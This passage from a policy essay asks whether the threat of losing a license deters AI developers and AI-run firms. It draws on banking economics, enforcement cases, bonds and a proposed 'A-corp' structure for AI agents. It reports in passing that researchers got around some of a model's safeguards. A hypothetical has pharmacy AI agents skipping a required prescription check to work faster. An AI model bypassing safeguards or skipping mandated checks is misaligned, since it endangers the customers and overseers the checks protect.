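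The findings therefore apply best to firms that might cause an accident larger than they could pay for. Suppose an AI developer worth $10 billion releases a model after too little testing, and the model does $50 billion of damage. The developer's owners lose at most the company, and other people bear the remaining $40 billion, much as the deposit insurer does when a bank fails. Owners who expect large future profits have a reason to test more carefully, provided that such an accident would end the business. The bank studies offer much less support for the idea that these owners wouldn't hide a test result from a regulator.

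Bank regulators also have tools that AI regulators lack. They can require owners to put in more capital and can see much of a bank's risk in its quarterly accounts. No comparable figure exists for the chance that a model will cause a disaster, so it would be harder for a regulator to notice that a developer had started to gamble.

The Texas study found that after the crash, a thrift's prospects mattered more than its current profits. By the same reasoning, a developer that loses money today may still be careful if it expects to earn a great deal later. A developer that has fallen far behind its competitors may need closer watching, because it has less to lose by rushing out a model.

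## Do regulators revoke licenses when it matters?

Once a company has broken a rule, closing it may harm its customers, its workers and perhaps the government itself by more than the benefit of making an example of it. A regulator who sincerely threatened to revoke its license may then back down, and past cases provide some evidence of how often that happens.

### Why a sincere threat may come to nothing

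Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, showed that a little leniency can do a lot of damage. In the basic model, much as in Alan Marcus's, the government closes any bank that can't cover its debts, so a bank with a valuable enough charter invests cautiously. Suarez then changed one rule, letting the owners of a failed bank keep the charter if they put in the missing money.

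The lenient rule protects depositors and keeps the bank open, but it also reduces the owners' loss. If a bank whose charter is worth $20 million ends the year $1 million short, its owners lose $20 million under the strict rule, but under the lenient rule they pay $1 million and carry on. Suarez found that under the lenient rule the bank will take as much risk as the law allows, however strict its capital requirements, if the interest rate exceeds the model's measure of the bank's market power.

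Banks that governments consider too big to fail are an extreme case. The authorities keep them open to protect the financial system, so the threat of closure no longer restrains them. Suarez concluded that these banks do best by taking more risk.

Acharya, another economist who modeled bank closure, found that keeping a bank with a large charter value open can nevertheless be optimal, because closure may destroy that value. If a bank is $5 million short but its business would be worth $50 million to whoever ran it, closing it is a waste. Leniency can therefore look best once the bank has chosen its risks, even though a strict rule is best beforehand.

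A more valuable license gives its holder more to lose, but it may also be harder to revoke. Suppose closing a company costs the public 10 cents for every dollar its license is worth, and the regulator values making an example of an offender at $1 billion. The regulator would then revoke only licenses worth up to $10 billion. Revocation would therefore be a real threat to a company with a $9 billion license but not to one with a $500 billion license.

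But a license can be valuable to its owner even if closing the business would do little harm to anyone else. A casino license may be worth a lot of money, but if the casino closes, gamblers can go to another one. By Williamson's reasoning about hostages, the ideal license would be worth a lot to the company and little to the government that can take it away. This suggests that regulators will act mainly against companies whose customers have alternatives.

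### Two companies that did not survive

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service, with immediate effect and no end date. Its main grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting, which Cruise disputed. A law firm hired by Cruise later blamed poor leadership and did not find that employees had set out to mislead officials.

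Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide within days of the suspension. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it cut about a quarter of its staff. It kept its California permit to test with a safety driver and gradually put cars with human drivers back on the road. In December 2024, General Motors (GM) stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited the cost of expanding and growing competition, so the suspension was not the only cause. But the lost permits did far more damage than the fines from state and federal authorities, which came to only about $2.1 million.

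Cruise is the closest precedent for withdrawing permission from an AI-operated service. It shows that a regulator can act within weeks against a company with a rich parent. But the closure did little harm to anyone else, because San Franciscans could still take a taxi, a bus or a driverless car from Cruise's rival Waymo. The misconduct that made the crash so damaging to Cruise was also human, since employees dealt with the officials.

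Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had about 85,000 employees when its client Enron collapsed in late 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and federal prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002. A jury convicted it of obstructing justice that June. Securities rules barred a convicted firm from auditing public companies, and Andersen agreed to stop by the end of August, though many clients had already left.

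In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction, because the judge had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. The Court did not declare the firm innocent. By then almost nothing was left of Andersen. A closed company can't recover its staff and clients the way it could recover a wrongly imposed fine.

Andersen's clients could move to four other large firms. A few months after Andersen's conviction was reversed, one of those four, KPMG, admitted to fraud over tax shelters. Prosecutors accepted $456 million and a promise of reform and did not seek a conviction. Many observers thought prosecutors were unwilling to reduce the number of large auditors to three. If so, Andersen's closure had made them less willing to risk closing another large firm.

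### Companies that kept their licenses

American law bars a company convicted of serious health care fraud from selling to Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programs. For a large drugmaker, this is close to losing a license. In September 2009, Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion, mainly over the illegal marketing of its painkiller Bextra. A subsidiary pleaded guilty and was excluded, while Pfizer kept selling to the programs. CNN found in 2010 that the subsidiary was a shell company that had never sold a pill. Pfizer had set it up in 2007, on the day its lawyers agreed that the subsidiary would plead guilty in an earlier case. One of the prosecutors defended the arrangement by pointing to patients who needed Pfizer's other drugs.

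Since 1992, a national bank convicted of money laundering has faced a hearing on whether to end its charter, but there is no known case of regulators using this power to close a large bank. Officials must consider, among other things, what senior managers knew and whether the local community would still have enough banking services. In December 2012, HSBC admitted to failures that had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. It paid $1.9 billion, but prosecutors deferred the criminal charges. A congressional committee's staff later found that senior Justice Department officials, fearing the effect on the financial system, had overruled colleagues who wanted to prosecute.

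Unlike HSBC, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, in October 2024. It paid about $3 billion and kept its charter, though regulators capped the size of its American business.

A conviction would have triggered the exclusion in Pfizer's case and the charter hearing in HSBC's. The penalty was still uncertain, because the trigger gave prosecutors a reason to charge a shell company or avoid a conviction altogether. A legislature that makes revocation of AI licenses mandatory should expect the same problem, because somebody will still have to decide whether a violation has occurred.

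Uber's disputes in London were over license renewal rather than revocation. Transport for London refused to renew the company's license in September 2017, citing how Uber reported serious crimes and checked its drivers. Uber had about 40,000 drivers in the city and kept operating while it appealed. In court it accepted that the refusal was justified but argued that it had since reformed, and in June 2018 a magistrate gave it a 15-month license. Transport for London refused renewal again in November 2019, after unauthorized drivers put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber again kept operating while it appealed, and won an 18-month license in September 2020.

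Uber does not fit the theory about alternatives very well, because Londoners had black cabs and, by 2019, several rival apps. It survived because the court judged whether it was fit to hold a license as of the day of the hearing. Like the bank owners in Suarez's second model, Uber could fix the problem after the authority caught the company. The threat did lead Uber to change its managers and procedures, but a company that can reform after it is caught has little reason to do so earlier.

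### What American law requires first

American administrative law gives license holders a similar second chance. Under 5 U.S.C. 558(c), an agency that wants to suspend or revoke a license must first tell the holder in writing what conduct might justify this, and give it an opportunity to show that it complies or to start complying. The law defines a license broadly enough to include approval of a single model. These rules would apply to AI licenses unless Congress wrote different ones.

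The agency can skip the warning if the violation was willful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. The public safety exception would probably cover a model that was about to help someone attack a power grid. The exception for willful violations restores much of the deterrence against deliberate misconduct, but courts disagree about whether "willful" includes careless disregard of the law or requires something close to deliberate wrongdoing. If an AI agent broke a rule without any employee knowing, its company would have a fair argument for a second chance.

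The Constitution also requires due process, which generally means a hearing before an official suspends or revokes a license. In urgent cases, the official can sometimes act first and hold the hearing later. In 1979 the Supreme Court allowed New York to suspend a horse trainer's license before any hearing when a drug test on one of his horses came back positive, but it required a prompt hearing afterwards.

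A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 tested how much procedural protection an AI developer can expect. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In late February and early March, the government told federal agencies to stop using Claude and declared the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of defense contracts. These actions took away a legal permission that Anthropic valued at billions of dollars a year, but they were not a license revocation, because the company could still sell to other customers.

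In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. Under her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), officials who cannot show urgency must notify the company, disclose their unclassified evidence and accept at least a written reply. In this case, an exchange of letters could have resolved the main fear in the Pentagon's four-page memorandum, which was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company can't reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems.

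Four weeks later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute. It stressed the deference that judges owe the military on national security, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account from a technology trade group. In October, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. The same conduct by one company led to opposite results in two courts within a month, so no manager could have reliably estimated the chance of losing.

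Appeals also weaken the threat of revocation by delaying the loss. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, as in the earlier examples, a company that stays open through a three-year appeal faces a loss about 27% smaller than if it had to close immediately. For an AI developer the difference could be much greater, because three years is several generations of models.

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, considered speed perhaps the most important quality of an AI regulator and worried that government lacks expertise in machine learning. Speed and careful procedure conflict, and vague rules make the conflict worse. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommended starting with broad principles, such as a duty to develop AI safely, because nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules, but acknowledged that principles are harder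 to enforce. An agency that wants to revoke a license for breaking a broad principle has to persuade a court of what the principle required. It may also face free-speech claims, a legal risk for model licensing that Mark (2025) examines in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*.

### When the government is a customer

The Pentagon found it hard to do without Anthropic, which it had just declared a supply chain risk. Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude, which was widely embedded in its systems, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Days before the ban, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. The day after officials completed the designation, the under secretary who had written the memorandum emailed Anthropic that the two sides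 were "very close" to a new contract.

Judge Lin treated this behavior as evidence that officials did not believe their own warnings. A future regulator acting in good faith could have the same problem. If a government declares a developer unfit while its own agencies keep using the developer's models, the company's lawyers can argue that the government does not believe its own finding. A government's dependence on a developer can therefore make revocation harder to defend in court as well as more disruptive.

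The government moved much faster against two AI models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

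The US lifted the order after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

The order was easier to impose because Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few businesses relied on it, and because older Claude models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* pointed out the older models to clients who needed a substitute. The export control statute also exempts such orders from section 558 and from most ordinary court review, so the department did not have to give Anthropic a warning or a chance to comply first.

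Acting so quickly had drawbacks. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including weaker ones and a competitor's, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. The company had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, the government had pulled a product over a dangerous capability that was already widely available. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval.

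OpenAI seems to have taken the order as a warning. Two weeks later, it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites this as a sign that voluntary review had become compulsory in practice. The order evidently changed a large developer's behavior, even though no one had threatened to close the company.

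### Penalties that a regulator might actually use

The Fable order points to the most promising remedy, which is to stop a company's new models and leave the old ones running. The Federal Reserve did something similar in February 2018, when it barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its existing size of about $1.95 trillion in assets after scandals that included millions of accounts opened without customers' consent. Because customers kept their accounts and branches stayed open, the Fed could keep the cap in place until June 2025.

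A freeze would hurt a fast-growing AI developer even more. Suppose its current models will earn $40 billion before they become obsolete, and its future models are worth $460 billion. A permanent ban on new models would take away 92% of the company's value without immediately shutting down any service. The ban would have to cover training and internal use as well as release, as some current bills would allow. Its drawbacks would grow over time, because customers would be left with aging models and the military might badly want the next one. A freeze of a year or two is therefore a more believable threat than a permanent one, and it could frighten the developer nearly as much if competitors are moving fast.

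The separate licenses Smith described for data centers, training and deployment would make such partial penalties simple. A regulator could withdraw permission to train and leave permission to deploy in place. It could also escalate from a warning to closer supervision, a freeze on new models, a suspension of the riskiest uses and finally revocation. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite called this an enforcement pyramid. A regulator that can only revoke licenses will often do nothing, and companies will know it. But with many steps, a company may decide that breaking a rule is worth a lower penalty, so the rules should let the regulator skip steps after a deliberate violation.

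Short license terms put the burden on the company to show that it deserves another one. Uber had to return to the authorities every year or two and keep up its reforms in the meantime. But American law weakens this remedy. Under section 558(c), if a company applies for renewal on time, its license for a continuing activity stays in force until the agency decides, so a slow agency extends the license by default.

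Frequent renewals also create more chances for mistakes and political pressure. The license in the earlier example earns $10 million a year and is worth $100 million if an honest holder never loses it. With a 10% chance of an unfair refusal at each renewal, it would be worth about $87 million if renewed every five years but only $53 million if renewed every year. Short terms make sense for a company on probation, as they did for Uber. If they applied to every company, licenses would be worth less, and companies would have less reason to fear losing them.

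Plans for keeping services running could make even the threat of full revocation more credible. Large American banks already have to explain in advance how the authorities could wind them up without a crisis. Regulators could require an AI developer to keep an older model ready as a substitute, help customers test the switch and arrange for another company to run its models in an emergency. The military may need less help than it seems, because the copies of Claude on its systems don't change and don't depend on Anthropic to keep working. The Pentagon could in principle go on using them after the company closed, if its contracts allowed this, but it would lose updates and technical support.

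Suarez proposed a more radical version for banks. The authorities would take over a failed bank and pay its owners only what its net assets would fetch in liquidation, with nothing for the value of the continuing business. New owners could then buy the bank and keep it open. The old owners would lose the charter's value, but customers would lose very little, so regulators would have much less reason to be lenient.

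A forced takeover might suit AI developers better than it suited Arthur Andersen, whose main asset was staff who could leave. A new operator with the model's parameters and enough compute could run it the next day. It would still need engineers to maintain the model and build a successor. The most likely buyers would be the company's few large rivals. Owners would also sue over the forced sale of their property, so Congress should make consent to a takeover a condition of the license. A takeover only helps when the fault lies with the company. If the model is dangerous, the new owner would also have to shut it down, and customers would lose their service.

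## Must a license be scarce to be worth keeping?

For decades New York City limited its yellow taxis to roughly 13,000 medallions, and by 2014 a single medallion sold for more than $1 million. An owner with that much to lose had good reason to obey the taxi commission. But a medallion was worth that much only because the city kept other cabs off the street. Critics of AI licensing expect it to protect today's developers from competition in the same way. Deterrence theory partly supports them, because the threat of revocation is stronger when a license protects its holder's profits.

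### How competition shrinks the stake

The difficulty builds up in four steps:

1. A firm fears revocation only if it earns more with its license than it could without it.
2. In a competitive market, it earns that extra profit only if customers pay more for quality they trust or if something keeps rivals out.
3. Trust may not bring in much. In Shapiro's model, the premium for quality is small when buyers notice bad quality quickly, and a business can often compare two AI models on its own work in an afternoon.
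4. A regulator who wants firms to have more at stake therefore needs a barrier to entry, which favors the firms already in the market.

The cost of starting up can also be a barrier, even without a limit on the number of licenses. Suppose the government licenses every developer that passes its tests, and a newcomer has to spend $2 billion before it can sell anything. Developers will keep entering until competition has cut the present value of each one's future profits to about $2 billion. Each developer then earns only an ordinary return on the $2 billion it spent, but it would still lose about $2 billion in future profits if it lost its license.

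Only costs the developer can't recover count. If the developer spent $1.5 billion of the $2 billion on chips it could resell at full price, it has $500 million at stake. With a one-in-ten chance of revocation, the threat would outweigh a dishonest gain of at most $50 million.

What a firm stands to lose with its license can also shrink after it has spent the money. If better algorithms let a newcomer build an equally good model for $200 million, new rivals will enter and push profits down to the level needed to recover that amount, even if older firms spent more. The cost of matching a given AI model tends to fall quickly, so a developer that doesn't keep spending to stay ahead will soon have little to lose.

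### Protecting profits to prevent gambling

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, worked out the trade-off between competition and caution for banks. In their model, banks compete for insured deposits by offering interest. Each bank then chooses between a prudent investment and a gamble, which pays more if it succeeds but has a lower average return. The regulator closes any bank that can't repay its depositors. A bank invests prudently if

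π_G − π_P ≤ (1 − θ)δV

Here π_G and π_P are the bank's expected profits this year from gambling and from prudence, θ is the chance that the gamble succeeds, δ is again the value today of a dollar next year, and V is what a prudent bank is worth at the start of a year. The left side is the one-off gain from gambling, and the right side is the expected loss of future profits.

Suppose a bank takes in $100 of deposits. The prudent investment returns $110, while the gamble returns $130 four times out of five and $20 otherwise. Let δ be 0.9.

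| What the bank owes savers after a year | Profit from prudence | Expected profit from gambling | One-off gain | Expected loss of future profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $101 | $9.00 | $23.20 | $14.20 | $16.20 |
| $102 | $8.00 | $22.40 | $14.40 | $14.40 |
| $105 | $5.00 | $20.00 | $15.00 | $9.00 |
| $110 | nothing | $16.00 | $16.00 | nothing |

The bank behaves prudently only if it pays savers no more than 2%, which means keeping $8 of every $10 it earns on their money. Competition for deposits barely changes the gain from gambling, but it quickly eliminates the future profits that would have deterred the bank from doing so.

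Regulators more often require owners to put in capital, which works like a bond because the owners lose it if the gamble fails. Hellmann and colleagues found that a higher requirement also lowers a bank's future profits, because capital costs the bank more than it earns. For a bank that cares enough about the future, that loss outweighs the benefit of having capital at risk, so at any given deposit rate more capital makes gambling more tempting. They showed that combining a capital requirement with a ceiling on deposit rates can always do better than a capital requirement alone.

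They also considered limiting the number of banks. This raises profits, but the remaining banks can still bid up interest rates to take customers from each other, so it is a clumsy way to get the same result. Where starting a bank is cheap, they suggested a license fee that, together with the other entry costs, equals the future profits a bank needs to stay prudent. Anyone willing to pay it could enter. The fee resembles Becker and Stigler's entrance fee for officials, and a government could abuse it in the same way.

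The closest AI equivalent of a deposit-rate ceiling would be a minimum price for access to models, which would be hard to defend to customers and might not protect profits for long. When American law capped deposit rates in the 1960s and 1970s, banks competed by giving away toasters and opening branches. AI developers could similarly spend their protected profits on bigger training runs, which would do little to improve safety.

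A more useful idea for AI is the "speed limit" on growth that Hellmann and colleagues mention in their conclusion. A gambling bank wants to expand fast while the gamble is paying off, so a limit on growth reduces what it can gain. The regulator doesn't have to protect anyone's profits. But the limit also holds back banks that are growing because they are better run.

Competition between banks is not always harmful. In *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking*, Matutes and Vives (2000) modeled two banks whose services differ, so each can keep some customers even when the other pays more interest. They found that, without deposit insurance, banks offer savers too much interest when competition is intense and a bank's failure would greatly harm outsiders. If the banks' services are identical, any harm to outsiders makes rates too high.

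If savers can observe how risky a bank's investments are, limiting interest rates or deposits is a sufficient remedy. If they can't, the regulator may also have to restrict what the bank invests in. Matutes and Vives also found that deposit insurance makes things worse under intense competition if every bank pays the same premium. Premiums that rise with risk instead lead to lower deposit rates and fewer failures.

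An AI developer's customers usually can't tell whether its next model might cause a disaster, and most of the victims would not be customers. By analogy, protecting developers' profits would not be enough. The government would still need to limit dangerous models directly, and it would then have less need to protect profits.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics of AI licensing object that it would hand the market to the companies asking for it. In 2023 it was opposed by two groups that seldom agree, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that Anthropic or OpenAI can absorb the cost of getting approval much more easily than a start-up. It accepts that the safety worries of OpenAI's Sam Altman are genuine, but suggests that economists were less surprised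 than most people when he asked for a license.

A fixed licensing cost is a larger burden for smaller developers. If getting and keeping a license costs every developer $50 million, that is 0.5% of the budget for a company that spends $10 billion on AI development over three years, but 25% for a rival that spends $200 million.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether governments could carry out four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the article, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, says licensing would need a dedicated agency, clear rules on who qualifies and standards for testing models before release, all of which could take years to establish. Licensing could also make the public less safe, because the burden might stop researchers with little money from doing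 useful safety work. But the brief says many of these problems also affect the other three proposals, so they are not a reason to prefer, say, mandatory audits to licensing.

The most vocal critic has been David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI czar, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He made the same charge against Amodei's plan for pacing AI development, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

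Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to government approval. Liability has the advantage that a start-up pays nothing until its product hurts someone. But like a fine, liability is weakest against a small firm that causes a very large accident.

Sacks's charge is more convincing against a general licensing agency than against Amodei's plan. The plan's waiting period would slow the leading companies, including Anthropic, and give their rivals time to catch up. Anthropic may well hope to gain from regulation in other ways, but its motives don't determine whom a particular rule would burden.

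Supporters of licensing have three main replies. The first is that the threshold can be set high enough to spare small firms, as the FRONTIER Act's July text does at 10^26 operations. Sacks answered this kind of argument in October 2026, when he attacked Anthropic's draft bill for setting its threshold at 10^25. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post).

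Sacks has a point about fixed thresholds. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $80 million today would cost $5 million in eight years, and many ordinary start-ups could afford it. The July FRONTIER text addresses this problem by letting officials raise its threshold.

Conflict-of-interest rules, such as those Blumenthal and Hawley wanted for their oversight body's staff, are another response to the risk of regulatory capture. They can stop an official from going easy on a future employer, but they don't limit a company's influence on the law itself. Anthropic, for example, was circulating its own bill in Congress before any agency existed.

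The third reply is that the market is already concentrated. Frontier models cost so much to build that few companies try, so a license would add little to the existing barrier. This is the most convincing of the three replies. If developers already earn large profits because few rivals can afford to compete, the government can deter misbehavior without limiting the number of licenses, as long as it can take those profits away from a company that misbehaves.

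The answer holds only while the profits last. New York's medallions lost most of their value within a few years of the arrival of Uber, whose drivers didn't need them. Good open-weight models could similarly erode a developer's profits, since customers can run them without paying the developer. Where the market does stay concentrated, revocation is harder to carry out.

### A bond instead of a barrier

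A firm can also have something to lose because it has handed over money in advance. It posts a bond, gets the money back if it leaves the business with a clean record, and forfeits it after proven misconduct. If F is the franchise value of its license, B is the bond and q is the chance of losing both, the threat outweighs a one-off gain G as long as

G ≤ q(F + B)

Even if competition has reduced F to zero, a 50% chance of losing a $90 million bond will offset a gain of $45 million. The government can offer these terms to every applicant, so it doesn't have to deny anyone a license to give the others something to lose.

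Posting a bond costs money, which lowers the value of the license, the same problem Hellmann and colleagues found with bank capital. The firm from the earlier examples earns $10 million a year from a license worth $90 million. If it posts a $50 million bond, and raising that money costs four percentage points more than the bond earns in interest, it loses $2 million a year. The license is then worth only $72 million, so the firm's total stake rises by $32 million rather than $50 million. If the gap were 11 points, the bond would add almost nothing to the stake.

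A large bond can also keep out firms that can't raise the money, which brings back the barrier it was supposed to avoid. A surety bond makes the requirement easier to meet. The firm pays a yearly premium to a financial company, the surety, which promises to pay if the firm misbehaves. At a premium of 2%, a $1 million bond costs $20,000 a year. If the surety has to pay, it can demand the money back from the firm, but a firm with no assets can't repay it. The victims would get their $1 million while the firm lost very little. A careful surety will therefore ask for collateral or turn risky firms away, and a firm that no surety will back is in much the same position as one refused a license.

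### Werbach's register of agents

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes bonds for AI agents as part of a registration scheme with three tiers:

- **Basic registration** gives an agent a unique identifier, so that courts and other businesses can tell which agent they are dealing with.
- **Standard registration** makes the agent a legal object with recorded attributes. These include its function, the deployer responsible for it, the data it may use and how much autonomy it has, according to Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*. In return, the deployer gets legal protections, including limited liability.
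- **Full registration** also requires a surety bond posted through a smart contract, which is a program that moves money when set conditions are met. The deployer must adopt a Ricardian contract, written so that both people and software can read it, for settling disputes.

This scheme is not a license, because nobody would judge an agent's fitness before registering it. Werbach expects the protections to attract deployers without a government mandate, and the records to give insurers enough information to price the risk. If insurers can price it, the scheme could produce the risk-based premiums that worked best in Matutes and Vives's model.

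Limited liability is a risky incentive, though. Suppose an agent with a $100,000 bond does $5 million of damage. Unless a court sets the protection aside, which Werbach's scheme allows as a backstop, the victims bear $4.9 million of the loss and the deployer has saved money by registering. The bond would have to grow with the harm the agent could do rather than with the size of the business using it.

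Blycha and colleagues point out that Werbach's bond and liability rules take effect only after an agent has acted. They favor software that checks an agent's authority before each action. They are promoting their own system, but they are right about Werbach's rules. A smart contract can pay out a bond in seconds, but someone must still decide whether the agent did anything wrong, and that may take as long as an ordinary lawsuit.

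### What a bond cannot cover

In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Cowen and Pearson examine a harder case, an agent that nobody can trace to a responsible person or company. They ask whether the law could influence such an agent by making it hold money it could lose. Several of the limits they find also apply to bonds for ordinary firms.

Some harms are larger than any practical bond. Very few firms could set aside $1 billion, the July FRONTIER text's threshold for catastrophic property damage. If the required bond is too high, the business may move somewhere with looser rules. Cowen and Pearson compare this to an 80% capital requirement for banks, which would push lending to companies that aren't banks.

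Money can't repair every harm, either. An agent that publishes a patient's psychiatric records can pay compensation, but it can't make the records private again. A firm may also come to treat the bond, like a fine, as a price worth paying.

A bond also applies only to those who post it. Broughel's *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* describes capital as an admission fee to the legitimate economy, which matters to an agent only if it needs something that economy sells. An operator with access to private hardware or stolen credentials can avoid the fee. An operator can also avoid it by registering a new agent for each risky job and abandoning it afterwards, unless the register links every agent to the people behind it.

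Finally, a developer that forfeits a $50 million bond can post another and carry on with the same model, whereas losing its license would force it to stop. A government that relies on bonds therefore still needs the power to revoke licenses, even if a license is worth almost nothing.

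## When an AI runs the firm, who is deterred by losing the license?

The threat of revocation works only on someone who would bear the loss and could prevent the misconduct. In an ordinary company, the owners would lose their investment and the managers their jobs. An AI manager has no salary, shares or career to lose. The threat could still influence the firm's owners, the company that developed the model, or the AI systems that run the firm. These parties differ greatly in what they would lose and in how much they could do to prevent misconduct.

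### Owners, developers and AI systems

Suppose a pharmacy chain with a license worth $90 million runs on agents that it rents from an AI developer. The agents start skipping a required prescription check to serve customers faster.

If the state revokes the license, the owners lose $90 million. They probably didn't know about the skipped checks, since people use agents to avoid watching every decision. But owners can make violations less likely by choosing a more law-abiding model, requiring human approval for risky steps or paying for monitoring. Suppose the agents have a 2% chance each year of committing a serious violation, and a violation has a 50% chance of leading to revocation. The owners' expected loss is $900,000 a year. If monitoring cut the chance of a violation to 0.5%, the expected loss would fall to $225,000, so the owners should be willing to pay up to $675,000 a year for monitoring.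 If the license were worth $1 million, the same monitoring would be worth only $7,500 a year.

The threat of losing the license can work on owners who never chose to break a rule, because it makes precautions worth paying for. It works less well on owners who profit from violations and would rather not look for them.

When an AI-run firm loses its license, the developer of its model loses one customer. If the pharmacies paid the developer $500,000 a year, a company with billions in revenue would hardly notice the loss. Yet the developer can do more than anyone else to prevent the misconduct, because it can retrain the model for every business that uses it. The party with the most control over the model also has the most to lose only when the AI-run firm is itself a developer.

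The AI systems could prevent the violation at almost no cost by running the check. It is much less clear what they would lose.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues want the law to act on AI agents directly because penalties on people are not enough. They compare an AI agent to a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder. Wal-Mart should be liable if its managers ordered the crime or could easily have prevented it. But a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart would have no direct way to deter the employee, who could have prevented the murder by not committing it.

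To punish an AI agent, the law first has to identify it. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a responsible human, much as banks have to know who their customers are. "Thick" identity identifies the agent itself, as a group of AI systems that together pursue a coherent set of goals. In the article's example, a household asks for faster internet. Seventeen copies of one model and several models from other companies work on the problem, and the house ends up using a defense contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist. The FBI could use thin identity to find out whose agents they were, but a court would need thick identity to determine which AI systems a penalty must affect to change their behavior.

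Penalizing the wrong AI doesn't deter misconduct. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if both twins are happy whenever either gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to Betty's crimes, so the law has to punish both. Copies of the same model could be indifferent to each other, like the first pair, or share goals, like the second.

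The A-corp would provide both kinds of identity. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Human owners register the A-corp and disclose who they are. A later change of ownership takes effect only once it is on the public record.
2. An AI manager receives a secret digital key, with which it can sign contracts, spend money and settle lawsuits for the A-corp.
3. The manager can give other AI systems limited permissions, such as one to make purchases of up to $100, and can withdraw them.
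4. Banks and suppliers check an agent's credentials against a public registry. If the agent exceeds its permission, the transaction fails, like a card payment over the limit.
5. The law treats anything an AI does with valid credentials as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp can't blame a subordinate agent, and its victims can sue for its assets.

Owners would normally have limited liability, though courts could make them pay the A-corp's debts if they had used it to hide a fraud or given it too little capital. Arbel and colleagues expect governments will eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for agents that deal with the public, because some businesses would prefer not to know whom they are dealing with.

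Nobody would have to work out in advance which AI systems share the same goals. An AI with different goals could spend the A-corp's money on them or lose it in a lawsuit, so a manager would have good reason to share its key only with systems it trusted. A-corps whose managers trusted the wrong systems would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, the surviving A-corps would behave like single agents with consistent goals, whose behavior a legal penalty could influence.

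The survival argument gives less reason to expect lawful behavior than it seems to. A-corps that keep their assets are more likely to survive, but that includes those that break the law without getting caught.

### Why a permission counts as a resource

The proposal depends on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis. Whatever its goal, an AI needs resources, above all compute, without which it can't run. Anyone who can take those resources away therefore has some influence over the AI, even if it has no feelings or fear of punishment.

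They count permissions as resources because many activities are illegal without them. Some investments, for instance, are open only to certain investors, and operating heavy machinery may require a license. An AI trying to run a pharmacy needs a license as much as it needs medicines to sell.

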